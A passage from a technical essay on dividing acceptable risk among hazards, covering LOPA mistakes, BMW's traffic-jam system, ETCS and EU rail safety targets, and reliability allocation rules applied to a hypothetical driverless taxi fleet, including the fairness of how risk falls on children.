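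Some studies also counted low staffing twice, first as a reason why people were unlikely to be in the danger area and again as a reason why an explosion was unlikely to kill anyone. If low staffing justifies a factor of 0.1, using it twice makes the risk look ten times lower than it is. Other studies drew the danger area too small. The guidance extends it to 250 metres from the tank for people outdoors and up to 400 metres for people in ordinary buildings. A smaller area contains fewer potential victims, which can lead the analyst to choose a looser target.

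Nearly all these errors make the required protection too weak. Chambers and Pearson don't say how many studies contained each one, so we can't tell from their review how far the industry had underestimated its risks. Stanley and colleagues have also seen errors in the other direction, such as requiring a SIL 3 system for minor accidents. In some cases, several mistakes cancelled out and the answer was roughly right.

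One response is to use fewer numbers. Nicholls and Smith suggest that, for some scenarios, a company could simply require one independent barrier against a minor accident, two against a more serious one, and so on. The Process Improvement Institute's *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026) treats LOPA as only one option and considers an experienced team's judgement excellent for most scenarios. It recommends the calculation mainly to keep decisions consistent.

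The institute also advises companies to stop adding barriers once a scenario just meets its target, because staff tend to bypass some when there are too many. It considers missed scenarios the greater danger, and says it has yet to find an accident in a scenario with enough properly designed and maintained barriers. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since investigators can nearly always find a flaw in a barrier that has failed. But the Buncefield reviews also found that companies had missed causes, and a better estimate of alarm reliability doesn't correct for a cause left out of the analysis.

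### BMW's benchmark

Werling and colleagues apply similar reasoning to BMW's traffic-jam system, which drives at up to 60 km/h on motorways. They set the total acceptable risk by comparison with human drivers, using made-up accident statistics. These give benchmarks of 9 × 10⁻⁷ injuries of any kind, 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe or worse injuries, and 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour of manual driving.

The system has to beat all three benchmarks by a safety factor greater than 1. With a factor of 2, for instance, it could cause at most 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ severe or worse injuries per hour. Werling and colleagues leave out crashes that other road users cause and the system can't prevent, so the comparison is fair only if the human statistics leave them out too.

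The engineers then list hazard scenarios, each paired with something dangerous the car might do. They describe each scenario only by what affects the consequences. Rain can make the car more likely to miss an obstacle, but it hardly changes the consequences if the car doesn't react at all, so they leave rain for a later stage. This keeps the list manageable, although Werling and colleagues know of no method that can guarantee it is complete.

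For brief situations, such as a blocked lane, the calculation starts with how often the situation occurs. For continuous ones, it multiplies the fraction of driving time spent in the situation by the hourly failure rate, the probability of a collision and the probability of an injury. Suppose the car spends 20% of its time behind lorries, any wrong acceleration there causes a crash, and one crash in ten is fatal. A share of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour then allows 10⁻⁹ / (0.2 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁸ wrong accelerations per hour spent behind lorries.

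### Accept the risk, change the product or add protection

Engineers have three options for each scenario. One is to accept the risk if it is tiny even when the car does nothing, as when a tree falls into the gap ahead. That risk is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour, or 0.4% of the human benchmark, but 250 such scenarios would use up all of it. Werling and colleagues imagine one report of a fallen tree on German motorways in ten years, but assume one every five years to be cautious.

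They can also change the product. If automatic lane changes would need a lower failure rate than the planned sensors can achieve, Werling and colleagues advise leaving the feature out. Restricting a system to easier conditions can make the benchmark stricter, because human drivers may also crash less in those conditions.

The remaining option is to set a safety requirement. For the partly blocked lane, for example, the car must fail to react in no more than 5 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters. The scenario's share of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour is a tenth of the human benchmark for deaths.

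With one encounter every 50 hours, the requirement amounts to 10⁻⁸ failures per hour of driving, on the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. ISO 26262 doesn't use this figure, and its tables put the same hazard in grade B, the second lowest. Werling and colleagues use the grade to decide how rigorously to develop the hardware and software. They use the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ failures per encounter to decide how often the sensors may miss the obstacle, which a company could not learn from the grade alone.

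### Why three sensor channels

Nobody could test such a requirement directly. Werling and colleagues calculate that a test would take about two million encounters without a failure, which would mean 100 million hours of driving.

They propose three separate channels instead, one using radar, one a camera and one lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Each channel tracks objects and requests emergency braking if one comes too close, and the car brakes when at least two channels request it. If each channel misses the obstacle with probability p and the channels fail independently, the car fails to brake with probability about 3p². Setting this equal to 5 × 10⁻⁷ gives p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴, or one miss in about 2,450 encounters.

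Werling and colleagues estimate a channel's failure probability by adding one to the number of misses and two to the number of encounters, then dividing the first sum by the second. A channel with no misses in 1,000 encounters therefore gets a failure probability of 1/1,002 instead of zero. By this formula, about 2,450 encounters without a miss would be enough for each channel, and all three can use the same encounters. The testing takes roughly 120,000 hours of driving instead of 100 million.

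The saving depends on the channels failing independently. If a single cause made two channels miss the obstacle in one encounter out of 10,000, the car would fail 200 times as often as allowed. Werling and colleagues describe the channels only as "mostly" independent, and train each on separate data to make simultaneous failures less likely.

Requiring two votes also prevents needless emergency stops, which can cause rear-end crashes. If any one channel could trigger the brakes, the car would miss fewer obstacles but would brake whenever a single sensor detected an object that wasn't there.

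### Why the shares are provisional

When the engineers first assign shares, they work from rough figures. They may estimate how often a scenario occurs from customers' cars, the chance of a collision from simulation, and the chance of injury from accident statistics. As better data arrive, the requirement changes even if the share doesn't. If blocked lanes turned out to occur every 25 hours instead of every 50, the car would be allowed to fail in at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters.

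If the sensors couldn't achieve that, the engineers could double the scenario's share to 2 × 10⁻⁹ and cut other shares by the same amount. New data can also change a hazard's ISO 26262 grade, which changes the development work required. Before release, the engineers simulate the finished design and check that the combined risk from all scenarios is within the total. After release, BMW monitors the cars and can temporarily switch the system off on particular stretches of road.

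Developers who can move shares between scenarios may be tempted to fit them to whatever the car achieves. Because the total is fixed, doing so doesn't increase the overall risk as long as the estimates for the other scenarios are sound.

### Permitted pedestrian impacts in Sweden

*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* bases the Swedish pedestrian limits on national injury data and an estimate of total hours driven. It sets them by impact speed because faster impacts cause worse injuries. The table combines three of the limits with the assumed time between encounters on each type of road to give the requirement for that road, which is the highest acceptable chance of an impact per encounter.

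| Road | Hours per encounter | Impact below 10 km/h | Impact at 10 to 20 km/h | Impact above 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban, 50 km/h | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Urban, 70 km/h | 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Highway, 100 km/h | 10,000,000 | No limit | No limit | 1 in 100 |

On the highway, the car could hit every pedestrian it met and still comply, provided the impacts were at low speed, because it would meet a pedestrian only once in ten million hours. This result depends on the assumed exposure rate. If pedestrians appeared ten times as often, perhaps because drivers were getting out of broken-down cars, the limit for fast impacts would fall to one in 1,000 encounters. The limits are rounded to powers of ten, so they are accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

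The paper then divides the permitted probability among the parts of the car that sense, plan and act. It proposes proving mathematically that the car never hits a pedestrian if every part meets its specification. An impact would then require at least one part to fail to meet its specification, so the probability of an impact is at most the sum of the parts' failure probabilities. To stay within 1 in 100, the engineers could allow 0.6% for sensing, 0.1% for planning and 0.3% for braking. They could test much of the sensing on recorded data before the rest of the car exists.

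The proof also assumes things about pedestrians, such as a maximum walking speed, and the paper does not assign a probability to these assumptions being wrong. The 1 in 100 covers only the slowest impacts. A sensing error could also lead to an impact above 40 km/h, for which the limit on the same street is one in a million. The carmaker would have to hold the three parts to that much smaller total, or show that nearly all their errors lead only to slow impacts.

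## Passing a rail safety target down to equipment and groups of people

A carmaker can divide a risk limit among a car's sensing, planning and braking because it designs the whole car. In rail, one manufacturer may equip the train and another the track, and the train may cross into a country where neither has worked. Rail engineers therefore write the train's and the track's shares of the limit into a common specification. European regulators also set limits for groups of people, such as passengers and trespassers, but they have not combined these with the equipment limits into one budget.

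### The core hazard of European train control

The European Train Control System (ETCS) is a signalling system designed to let trains run across national borders. Trackside equipment sends the train limits on how far and how fast it may go. An onboard computer shows these limits to the driver and applies the brakes if the train exceeds them. At Level 1, the messages come mainly from balises, transponders fixed to the track that the train reads as it passes over them. At Level 2, a control centre called a radio block centre sends most of them by radio.

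Engineers give a rail safety system a tolerable hazard rate, which is the highest acceptable frequency of one dangerous condition. The condition does not always cause an accident. For example, when a train overruns its stopping point, the line ahead may be empty. Suppose regulators accept one fatal accident from overruns in ten billion hours, and one overrun in 20 is fatal. The tolerable hazard rate is then 10⁻¹⁰ / 0.05 = 2 × 10⁻⁹ overruns per hour.

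UNISIG's *Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (version 4.0.0, 2023) defines the core hazard as "Exceedance of the safe speed or distance as advised to ETCS". The words "as advised to ETCS" limit the hazard to exceeding the values ETCS was given. If a planner enters a speed limit that is too high for a curve and the train keeps to it, the train may derail, but the core hazard has not occurred.

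UNISIG, a group of signalling manufacturers that includes Alstom, Hitachi Rail and Siemens, sets a tolerable hazard rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for the on-board equipment and another 10⁻⁹ per hour for the trackside equipment. It reserves a third of each limit for the link between the two. The table gives the shares in units of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

| | On-board equipment | Trackside equipment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
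| Own functions | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Link between train and track | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

No separate supplier provides the link, because its functions run in equipment on the train or beside the track. Splitting the link's share of the safety target between the train and trackside equipment lets each supplier prove compliance without knowing who built the other equipment.

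The 2009 version, UNISIG's *Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS*, reached the same shares by dividing a single total. The railways had chosen a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for each train, and the safety authorities of France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom had approved it. UNISIG gave a third each to on-board functions, trackside functions and the link, then split the link's third equally between on-board and trackside.

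The 2023 version sets two separate limits and states no total. The trackside limit is now a reference value, so a railway may install less reliable trackside equipment if a risk assessment shows that it is good enough and places no extra requirements on trains. The on-board limit stays compulsory, which makes sense because a train takes its equipment into every country it visits, while the trackside equipment on a quiet branch line affects only the trains that run there. But if that line uses less reliable equipment, the total for a train on it may exceed the original 2 × 10⁻⁹.

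### From a share to a single transponder

UNISIG sets further limits for particular faults in the link. For example, each side may let through a corrupted radio message at most 10⁻¹¹ times an hour. The on-board equipment may fail to detect a group of balises up to 10⁻⁷ times an hour, which is 300 times its entire share for the link.

The two figures are compatible because a missed group rarely leads to the core hazard. Most groups are linked, which means that the train has their locations in advance and can react if one doesn't appear. UNISIG assumes that only one group in 1,000 is unlinked on high-speed lines, and four in 1,000 on conventional lines. A railway with many more unlinked groups has to analyse the effect, because its trains could exceed the tolerable hazard rate even if all the equipment met its requirements.

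Where missing a balise group could be dangerous, the group must contain at least two balises. The probability that each balise is undetectable must be less than 2 × 10⁻⁵. If two balises fail independently, the probability that both are undetectable is less than 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Exposure is measured per hour of a model journey. In that hour, a high-speed train covers 260 km and passes through the areas of three radio block centres, while a conventional train covers 80 km and passes through the area of one. The trackside limit applies to the combined ETCS equipment in the area the train visits during the journey, not to each device separately.

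UNISIG excludes from these limits mistakes by drivers, signallers and maintenance staff that ETCS is not designed to prevent. It also excludes forged radio messages, because "the rate of malicious attacks cannot be estimated". Protection against forgery depends on a cryptographic code, and the operator has to show that it keeps the keys secret. The tolerable hazard rate therefore covers equipment failures, and trains could go too far or too fast more often than that rate.

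Data from outside the system is another weak point. In 2009, UNISIG required such data to be prepared to safety integrity level 4, the strictest level. Under the 2023 version, the quality must be "appropriate to the required safety level", and the minimum for some information about the train's length is level 2. Project teams must then decide whether level 2 is enough for their line.

There is also no standard boundary between the on-board equipment and the rest of the train. Each supplier has to state where its system ends, and an adapter between the two systems may belong to either. If both suppliers left it out, the adapter would get no share of the safety target, like an incident that fits no row of a carmaker's table.

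The same difficulty arises with trains that drive themselves. *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (Europe's Rail, 2026) analyses three modules of an automated train, including the driving module, and leaves perception and remote driving to other parts of the project. Failures in the three modules could cause accidents with several deaths. Some hazards may come from a combination of faults in parts that are analysed separately. For example, if perception reports an obstacle slightly late and the driving module brakes slightly too gently, the train could hit the obstacle even though each fault alone would be harmless.

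### One limit for every function

ETCS has its own specification, but a train also has doors, brakes and many other systems. For these, the EU introduced harmonised design targets in 2015. They apply to electrical and electronic functions whose failure could lead directly to a fatal accident. Cozzarin, Guesdon and Roland (2016), in *A Safety Allocation Methodology for a New Train Development*, give the two limits:

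- If a failure could directly cause a catastrophic accident, meaning one with several deaths, it may occur at most 10⁻⁹ times per operating hour.
- If it could directly cause a critical accident, which endangers only a few people but could kill at least one, the limit is 10⁻⁷.

The word "directly" matters because another barrier may prevent the accident. Suppose a train derails only if an axle bearing overheats and a detector fails to warn of it. If bearings overheat 10⁻⁵ times an hour, the detector can miss one in 10,000 and still keep derailments at 10⁻⁹ an hour.

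UNISIG uses these targets, with an extension, for a second hazard that was not in the 2009 version. In some situations ETCS lacks the safe speed and distance, so the driver is responsible for them, but a faulty display could still mislead the driver. The on-board equipment gets the whole allowance because the trackside contribution is negligible. The display may show a false speed at most 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour and fail to show a warning at most 10⁻⁴ times an hour. These limits are far looser than 10⁻⁹, partly because an attentive driver may notice that something is wrong.

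### Why the EU did not divide a national total

The EU railway agency's *Guideline for the application of harmonised design targets (CSM-DT) for technical systems* (Jovicic, 2017) explains this choice on the grounds that railways are too complex and too different from one another for regulators to define one overall limit for everything that affects safety. Dividing a national total would also give the same door control a different share in each country, depending on what else could go wrong there.

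A common limit for each function allows countries to recognise one another's assessments. A manufacturer that shows its door control meets the applicable target, and satisfies the accompanying requirements on development and integration, can use that assessment throughout the EU. A country may demand a stricter target only through a formally notified national rule, and only if it needs one to maintain its existing level of safety.

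The targets are optional, and a company may instead follow an established code of practice or compare its system with a similar one already in use. The targets do not apply to purely mechanical parts, such as wheel axles. They cover only random hardware failures, so manufacturers must deal with design and software errors through their development process.

Cozzarin and colleagues, who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, show how a calculation can hide such errors. Suppose two channels each fail 10⁻⁵ times an hour, and a monitor stops the train within one second of either failing. The rate at which the second channel also fails within that second is

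2 × (10⁻⁵)² × 1/3,600 ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ per hour.

This is far below 10⁻⁹, so two channels of ordinary quality would appear to be more than enough if they failed independently. But they can fail together if both run the same faulty software, so Cozzarin and colleagues ignore the one-second detection time when they grade the second channel. That channel then has to reduce the risk by a factor of 10,000, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹, which they assign to safety integrity level 3. Because practice in this area needed clarifying, Ouedraogo, Beugin and colleagues (2018) used comments from railway organisations to write a guide to assigning these levels to functions on trains.

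As with aviation's 10⁻⁹, nobody has to add up the failure rates of the separate functions. Cozzarin and colleagues say they aim to control each accident scenario, "not to make a sum of the scenarios leading to the hazard".

Jovicic requires engineers to define each function at the lowest level where its failure could directly kill someone, which may mean grouping smaller functions together. A manufacturer therefore can't inflate the total by claiming a separate 10⁻⁹ for every circuit board that contributes to emergency braking. It can still raise the total by adding new functions, each with its own allowance.

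The targets correspond to existing safety levels in European railways, according to Jovicic. This is a reasonable basis for trains like those already in service, but a weaker one for trains with many more safety-critical electronic functions. For those trains, regulators would have to rely on accident statistics to find out whether the total risk had become too high.

### Limits for groups of people

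The EU collects such statistics for several groups and bases limits on each country's own record. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Common Safety Method on Common Safety Targets* gives two aims: to keep safety from getting worse in any member state and to bring national levels closer together over time. Common safety targets are minimum standards every country must meet. National reference values measure the harm on each country's railway between 2004 and 2009 relative to the amount of traffic.

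There are five groups:

- passengers, including people trying to get on or off a moving train
- employees and contractors at work
- people using level crossings
- trespassers
- others, such as a person on a platform who isn't travelling.

A sixth limit covers the risk to society, which here means the combined risk to all these people. *Common approach for supervising the railway safety performance* (El Koursi and Tordai, 2006) reports a proposal that also included environmental damage, the loss of public trust, and the harm caused when frightened passengers switch to driving. These effects are much harder to measure than deaths.

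The European Union Agency for Railways' *Assessment of achievement of safety targets* (2023) uses a weighted total like the one used on British railways, counting a serious injury as a tenth of a death. The agency tests each group in four steps.

1. It compares the latest year with the reference value. A country at or below the value passes.
2. Otherwise, it compares a weighted average of the last five years with the reference value plus 20%. If the country is still above the limit, the agency removes its worst accident from the average, provided that accident was more severe than any in the 2004–2009 data.
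3. It checks whether the country also failed in the previous two years. A first failure in three years doesn't count against it.
4. It checks whether the number of significant accidents has risen. If it has, the agency reports a "probable deterioration" of safety, and otherwise a "possible deterioration".

Regulators based these limits on each country's past safety record, much as GAMAB compares a new system with an existing one. They did not divide an acceptable total among the groups, as a risk budget would. A country whose railways were dangerous in 2004 therefore has a looser limit than one whose railways were safe, and its passengers have less protection.

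### The 2023 results

The 2023 assessment used data from 2017 to 2021 for 25 EU countries and Norway. The European Union Agency for Railways found a possible deterioration for "others" in Czechia, Germany, Portugal and Slovakia, and for staff in Slovakia. These four countries had to send the European Commission a report explaining the likely causes. The agency found no probable deterioration in any country, and all countries passed for passengers, level-crossing users, trespassers and society as a whole.

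The failures for "others" may be partly due to the data. The agency notes that countries under-reported some accidents in this group during the reference period, and that the reference values come from a source that grouped accidents differently from the one used today. Either problem could make a country's safety record appear to worsen when nothing had changed on its railway.

Small numbers cause false alarms too, as the agency acknowledges for staff and "others". Suppose a country's reference value corresponds to two deaths a year and its true risk hasn't changed. Chance alone would put its plain five-year average more than 20% above the reference about one time in five. At 50 deaths a year, this would happen only about one time in 1,000.

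The test can also miss real deterioration. If a country had 100 deaths a year in the reference period, improved to 40 and then slipped back to 80, it would pass every year, assuming constant traffic. The European Union Agency for Railways strongly recommended new reference values for this reason, but it still used the old ones in its *Report Assessment of achievement of safety targets* (2025). The page introducing the 2026 edition lists outdated reference values among the method's known weaknesses.

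The assessment is also slow. The agency published its report in March 2023, but the data ended in 2021 and so did not include the train collision at Tempi, Greece, that February. Even when such an accident enters the data, the agency can leave it out of the five-year average if it is severe enough. This prevents one rare disaster from dominating the average for years, but excluding a country's worst accident means the limit barely reflects its risk of catastrophe.

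To find problems more precisely, the European Union Agency for Railways (2023) proposed assessing individual railway operators statistically to identify those with unusually high or low risk. A draft regulation and its annexes (European Commission, *Annexes to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... supplementing Directive (EU) 2016/798*, 2025) would establish common methods for these assessments.

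### Attempts to connect the two kinds of limit

When the EU was preparing its common rail safety targets, researchers looked for a way to derive limits for equipment from the limits for people. El Koursi and Tordai list five ways to divide the risk. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Division by | Example of a part that gets a share |
|---|---|
| Subsystem | Signalling |
| Cause of the hazard | Human error |
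| Function | Detecting whether a section of track is occupied |
| Type of hazard | A train overruns its stopping point |
| Type of accident | A collision between two trains |

These divisions describe the railway at different levels of detail. An accident limit, for instance, has to be translated into limits for hazards and functions before it can become a requirement for equipment. El Koursi and Tordai recommend a division by function, using a list that the member states had already endorsed. All countries need to detect trains, even if they use different equipment, so they can share a target for that function.

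This approach raises a problem of responsibility because European law separates the company that manages the track from the companies that run the trains, and some functions need both. ETCS solved this for one function by giving each side a fixed share. For a whole railway, somebody would have to settle many such divisions at once.

Rafrafi and El Koursi (2008), in *Risk Apportionment For Railway Systems Using Constraint Programming*, suggest using a computer for this task. In constraint programming, an engineer lists the unknown quantities and the conditions they must meet, and software searches for combinations that satisfy all the conditions. Here the unknowns are the targets for the railway's functions, and the conditions come from the common safety targets and from how the functions depend on one another. In *Safety Levels Apportionment in Railway System*, Rafrafi, El Koursi and Bourdeaud'Huy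 (2008) also address how to divide the common targets.

Suppose train detection, signalling and braking share a limit of 10 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, and a failure of any one is dangerous. The engineer gives each function one or more whole units of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Detection needs at least 4 units because existing train detectors can't do better, and braking may have at most 3 because its failure also contributes to another hazard. Twelve combinations use up the limit exactly. One is 4 units for detection, 3 for signalling and 3 for braking, and another is 8, 1 and 1. The software can find all twelve, but the first requires better detectors from the track manager and the second requires better brakes from the train operator, so the two companies still have to agree on which to use.

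## Rules for choosing the shares

Software can list every division of the total risk that keeps a railway within its limits, but somebody still has to choose one. Since the 1950s, reliability engineers have had rules for dividing a machine's permitted failure rate among its parts. The same arithmetic can divide a permitted rate of deaths among incident types.

This section compares the rules using a hypothetical example of a fleet of driverless taxis with a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. Only three types of collision can kill anyone. The prototype would cause 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour in total, so the company has to make it ten times safer.

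| Taxi collides with | Present deaths per hour | Components | Cost factor k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 20 | 1 |
| An adult on foot | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 30 | 2 |
| A child on foot | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 50 | 5 |

The components are the hardware and software that must work for the taxi to avoid the collision. The cost factor shows how expensive it is to make that type of collision rarer. Here it is highest for children, who are small and may run into the road without warning.

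### Rules that ignore cost

Equal shares give each type a third of the limit, or 3.3 × 10⁻⁸. Aviation regulators used this rule when they divided 10⁻⁷ by 100. *MIL-HDBK-338B*, a reliability handbook for US military equipment, considers the rule reasonable when engineers know nothing about a system except how many parts it has. The rule's main weakness is that the targets don't depend on how hard they are to meet.

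The ARINC method, named after the company that developed it, divides the limit in proportion to present rates:

share of type i = B × rᵢ / (r₁ + r₂ + r₃)

where B is the total limit and rᵢ is the present rate of type i. The taxis' shares are 5, 3 and 2 × 10⁻⁸, so every type has to become ten times rarer. Engineers still use the idea. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) suggests dividing a safety function's permitted failure probability according to experience and the proportions of failures in similar installations.

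Davison (1972) objects in *The Use of Lagrangian Multipliers for Optimum Reliability Allocation* that the method does nothing to correct a part's unreasonably high present failure rate. For example, if the taxi company has neglected to prevent collisions with other vehicles, it gets the largest allowance for them.

The AGREE method comes from a 1957 report by an American advisory group on electronic equipment. It gives a part more room if the part is complex or if its failures seldom matter. The permitted failure rate of part i is

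λᵢ = (nᵢ / N) × (−ln R) / (wᵢtᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of elements in the part, N is the number in the whole system, R is the required probability of completing a mission without a system failure, tᵢ is the time the part operates, and wᵢ is the probability that its failure makes the system fail.

Reliability Analytics' *Reliability Allocation* gives the example of a system with four parts of 20 modules each, which must have a 90% chance of completing a four-hour mission. Each part must average 152 hours between failures. If one part has 40 modules instead, it needs to average only 95 hours, but each of the others needs 190. If a part has 20 modules but only a tenth of its failures would make the mission fail, it needs only 13 hours.

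For the taxis, dividing by the number of components gives shares of 2 × 10⁻⁸, 3 × 10⁻⁸ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. The importance factor then converts these death rates into failure rates. If one in ten failures to detect a child is fatal, the children's share of 5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour allows 5 × 10⁻⁷ such failures per hour.

ReliaSoft's *AGREE Allocation Model* shows that the method is still available in reliability software. Davison considers it more realistic than the ARINC method, but points out that the number of elements is a poor guide to difficulty when the elements differ. Importance is also hard to judge early in a design.

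Engineers can instead rate the difficulty directly. In one method in *MIL-HDBK-338B*, they score each part from 1 to 10 for intricacy, immaturity of the technology, operating time and harshness of the environment, then multiply the four scores. In the handbook's example, a guidance system scores 10 × 10 × 5 × 5 = 2,500 out of a total of 7,720 for all parts, so it is allowed about a third of the permitted failures. SaRS's *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* likewise warns against expecting untried technology to be as reliable as a mature equivalent. Difficulty scores don't measure how much an improvement will cost.

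### The least-cost rule

A company that can estimate costs can look for the cheapest division. Let Cᵢ(fᵢ) be the cost of reducing type i to a frequency fᵢ. The company wants to minimise

C₁(f₁) + C₂(f₂) + … + Cₙ(fₙ)

while keeping within the limit for every severity class j:

c₁ⱼf₁ + c₂ⱼf₂ + … + cₙⱼfₙ ≤ Lⱼ

As in the quantitative risk norm, cᵢⱼ is the fraction of type i's occurrences that end in class j. The standard technique, called Lagrange multipliers, attaches a price μⱼ to each limit. The price is the amount the company would save, per unit, if the limit were slightly looser. A limit that the company doesn't reach has a price of zero. At the cheapest division, every type that the company is reducing satisfies

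−dCᵢ/dfᵢ = μ₁cᵢ₁ + μ₂cᵢ₂ + …

The left side is the cost of reducing type i a little further, and the right side is the value of the room this would free under all the limits that type i counts toward. If the two sides differed for some type, the company could save money by reducing that type more and another less, or the reverse.

Suppose each cost is kᵢ times the natural logarithm of the reduction factor:

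Cᵢ = kᵢ ln(rᵢ / fᵢ)

Every halving of a type's rate then costs the same amount. This is plausible if the company keeps adding independent safeguards of similar price and quality, but it becomes too optimistic once the easy improvements run out. The left side of the condition is now kᵢ/fᵢ. With a single limit B on deaths, and with rates that already count deaths, every cᵢⱼ is 1. The condition becomes kᵢ/fᵢ = μ, or fᵢ = kᵢ/μ. Since the shares must add up to B,

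fᵢ = B × kᵢ / (k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ)

For the taxis, the factors 1, 2 and 5 add up to 8, so the shares are 1.25, 2.5 and 6.25 × 10⁻⁸. The formula no longer includes the present rates, so an incident type does not get a larger share for having a high present rate. The table compares the four rules, with k in millions of euros.

| Rule | Vehicles (10⁻⁸ per hour) | Adults (10⁻⁸ per hour) | Children (10⁻⁸ per hour) | Cost (€ million) |
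|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 16.1 |
| ARINC | 5 | 3 | 2 | 18.4 |
| AGREE | 2 | 3 | 5 | 14.8 |
| Least cost | 1.25 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 14.5 |

AGREE comes close to the minimum only because the types with more components also happen to cost more to reduce.

When there are several limits, an incident type that draws on two scarce ones is allowed fewer incidents. In the earlier example of slow and fast pedestrian collisions, the limits were 1,000 light injuries, 300 moderate injuries and 10 deaths per billion hours. If both kinds of collision have the same k and now happen more often than allowed, the cheapest plan allows about 742 slow collisions and 125 fast ones per billion hours. This plan uses up the limits for moderate injuries and deaths but only 557 of the 1,000 light injuries allowed, so the limit for light injuries has a price of zero. Allowing one more death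 would save the company 14.5 times as much as allowing one more moderate injury.

### When a share exceeds the present rate

The simple formula works only if each type's share is below its present rate. If the prototype killed children at only 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, the formula would still give child deaths a share of 6.25 × 10⁻⁸ and count the increase in deaths as a saving. The company should leave that type at 4 × 10⁻⁸ and divide the remaining 6 × 10⁻⁸ between the other two in the ratio 1 to 2, giving them 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 4 × 10⁻⁸.

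*MIL-HDBK-338B* gives an example of a system that needs all three of its parts and must work 70% of the time. The parts work 80%, 85% and 90% of the time and are equally hard to improve. The way to reach 70% with the least effort is to raise the two weaker parts to 88.2% and leave the best one unchanged.

Some failure rates may also be too low for any design to achieve. Davison divides $2,500 among the three parts of a vibration recorder to make it as reliable as possible. His first calculation gives one part a failure rate lower than anyone can achieve, so he sets that part's rate to the achievable minimum, which costs $1,400, and divides the remaining $1,100 between the other two parts.

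In practice, improvements often come in steps, and a computer can then compare the combinations. In an example from Reliability Analytics, two parts start at 95% reliability. Raising the first to 98% costs $16,500, while the same improvement to the second costs $81,200. Improving only the first is enough to reach the system's target.

Cost estimates don't always need to be precise. ENW, the Dutch Expertise Network for Flood Protection, divides the permitted probability of a flood among the ways a levee can fail, and suggests larger shares for failures that are expensive to prevent. It also finds that doubling or halving a share barely changes the size of a levee. A 24% share has practically the same effect as any share between 10% and 50%, so only the smallest shares are worth adjusting. In the taxi example, the share for children varies threefold between the rules, but the most expensive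 division costs only 27% more than the cheapest.

### How the cheapest division can harm one group most

The least-cost rule assigns the largest share of the acceptable risk to the incidents that are most expensive to prevent. Under this rule, the taxis, operating 30 million hours a year, would kill an average of three people a year, 1.9 of them children. If protecting children were even harder, nearly all the victims could be children, even though nobody intended this.

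Warg and colleagues consider this outcome hardly acceptable, even if the taxis kill fewer people than human drivers do, and they conclude that defining incident types involves ethics. A company that used a single row for all pedestrians might never notice the problem, which becomes visible when children and adults have separate rows. Sensors can at least partly tell children from adults. For groups that sensors can't recognise, such as deaf people, the company could still look for an imbalance in accident records.

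The harm can also fall on poorer people. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) considers cars that set their following distance based on the damage a crash would do to each vehicle. Since heavier vehicles tend to do more damage, this could eventually lead to more crashes with smaller, cheaper cars.

Asking people which division feels least harmful may not help. *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes* (2021) proves that, in its model, concentrating a fixed amount of harm on a minority of the population minimises perceived harm. This can happen when people overestimate small risks, because harm spread thinly then seems larger.

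### Limits for each group

Someone who wants only to minimize total harm has no reason to limit any group's share. The least-cost rule suits this view because the cheapest way to reach a given total also prevents the most deaths for the money spent. Suppose the company has only the €14.5 million that the least-cost division requires, and a regulator limits child deaths to 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Meeting this limit takes €11.5 million, which leaves only €3 million to protect everyone else. Child deaths fall from 1.9 to 0.6 a year, but total deaths rise from 3 to about 8.

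This objection is much weaker when the total is fixed, as it is in a risk budget. The company then needs another €3.4 million to protect children while keeping total deaths at three a year. That division still shifts some of the risk to other people, and avoiding the shift would take €5.7 million instead. The fairer division increases total deaths only if the company can't raise the extra money.

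A second position is that no individual's risk should exceed the same maximum. If that maximum is m a year, a group of P people may suffer at most m × P deaths a year, or m × P / H per hour when the fleet drives H hours a year. Suppose the taxis serve a city with 800,000 adults and 200,000 children. Under the least-cost rule, each child's yearly risk is about 9.4 × 10⁻⁶, ten times an adult's risk as a pedestrian. A maximum of 3 × 10⁻⁶ would limit the children's share to

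3 × 10⁻⁶ × 200,000 / 30,000,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

The company can then divide the remaining 8 × 10⁻⁸ at the lowest cost by allotting 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ to other vehicles and 5.3 × 10⁻⁸ to adult pedestrians.

*Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) argues for distributing risk fairly as well as reducing total harm. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) combines these aims when choosing a car's path, by weighing total risk, differences in risk between people, and the worst harm that could happen to anyone. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses the same three principles to train a car's driving policy. If one path gives two people risks of 1 and 5 and another gives each of them a risk of 4, the first has the lower total and the second is more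 equal. The choice between them depends on the weights, which somebody has to set. The worst-harm principle ignores probability, so it can't be used to set a maximum frequency for a group.

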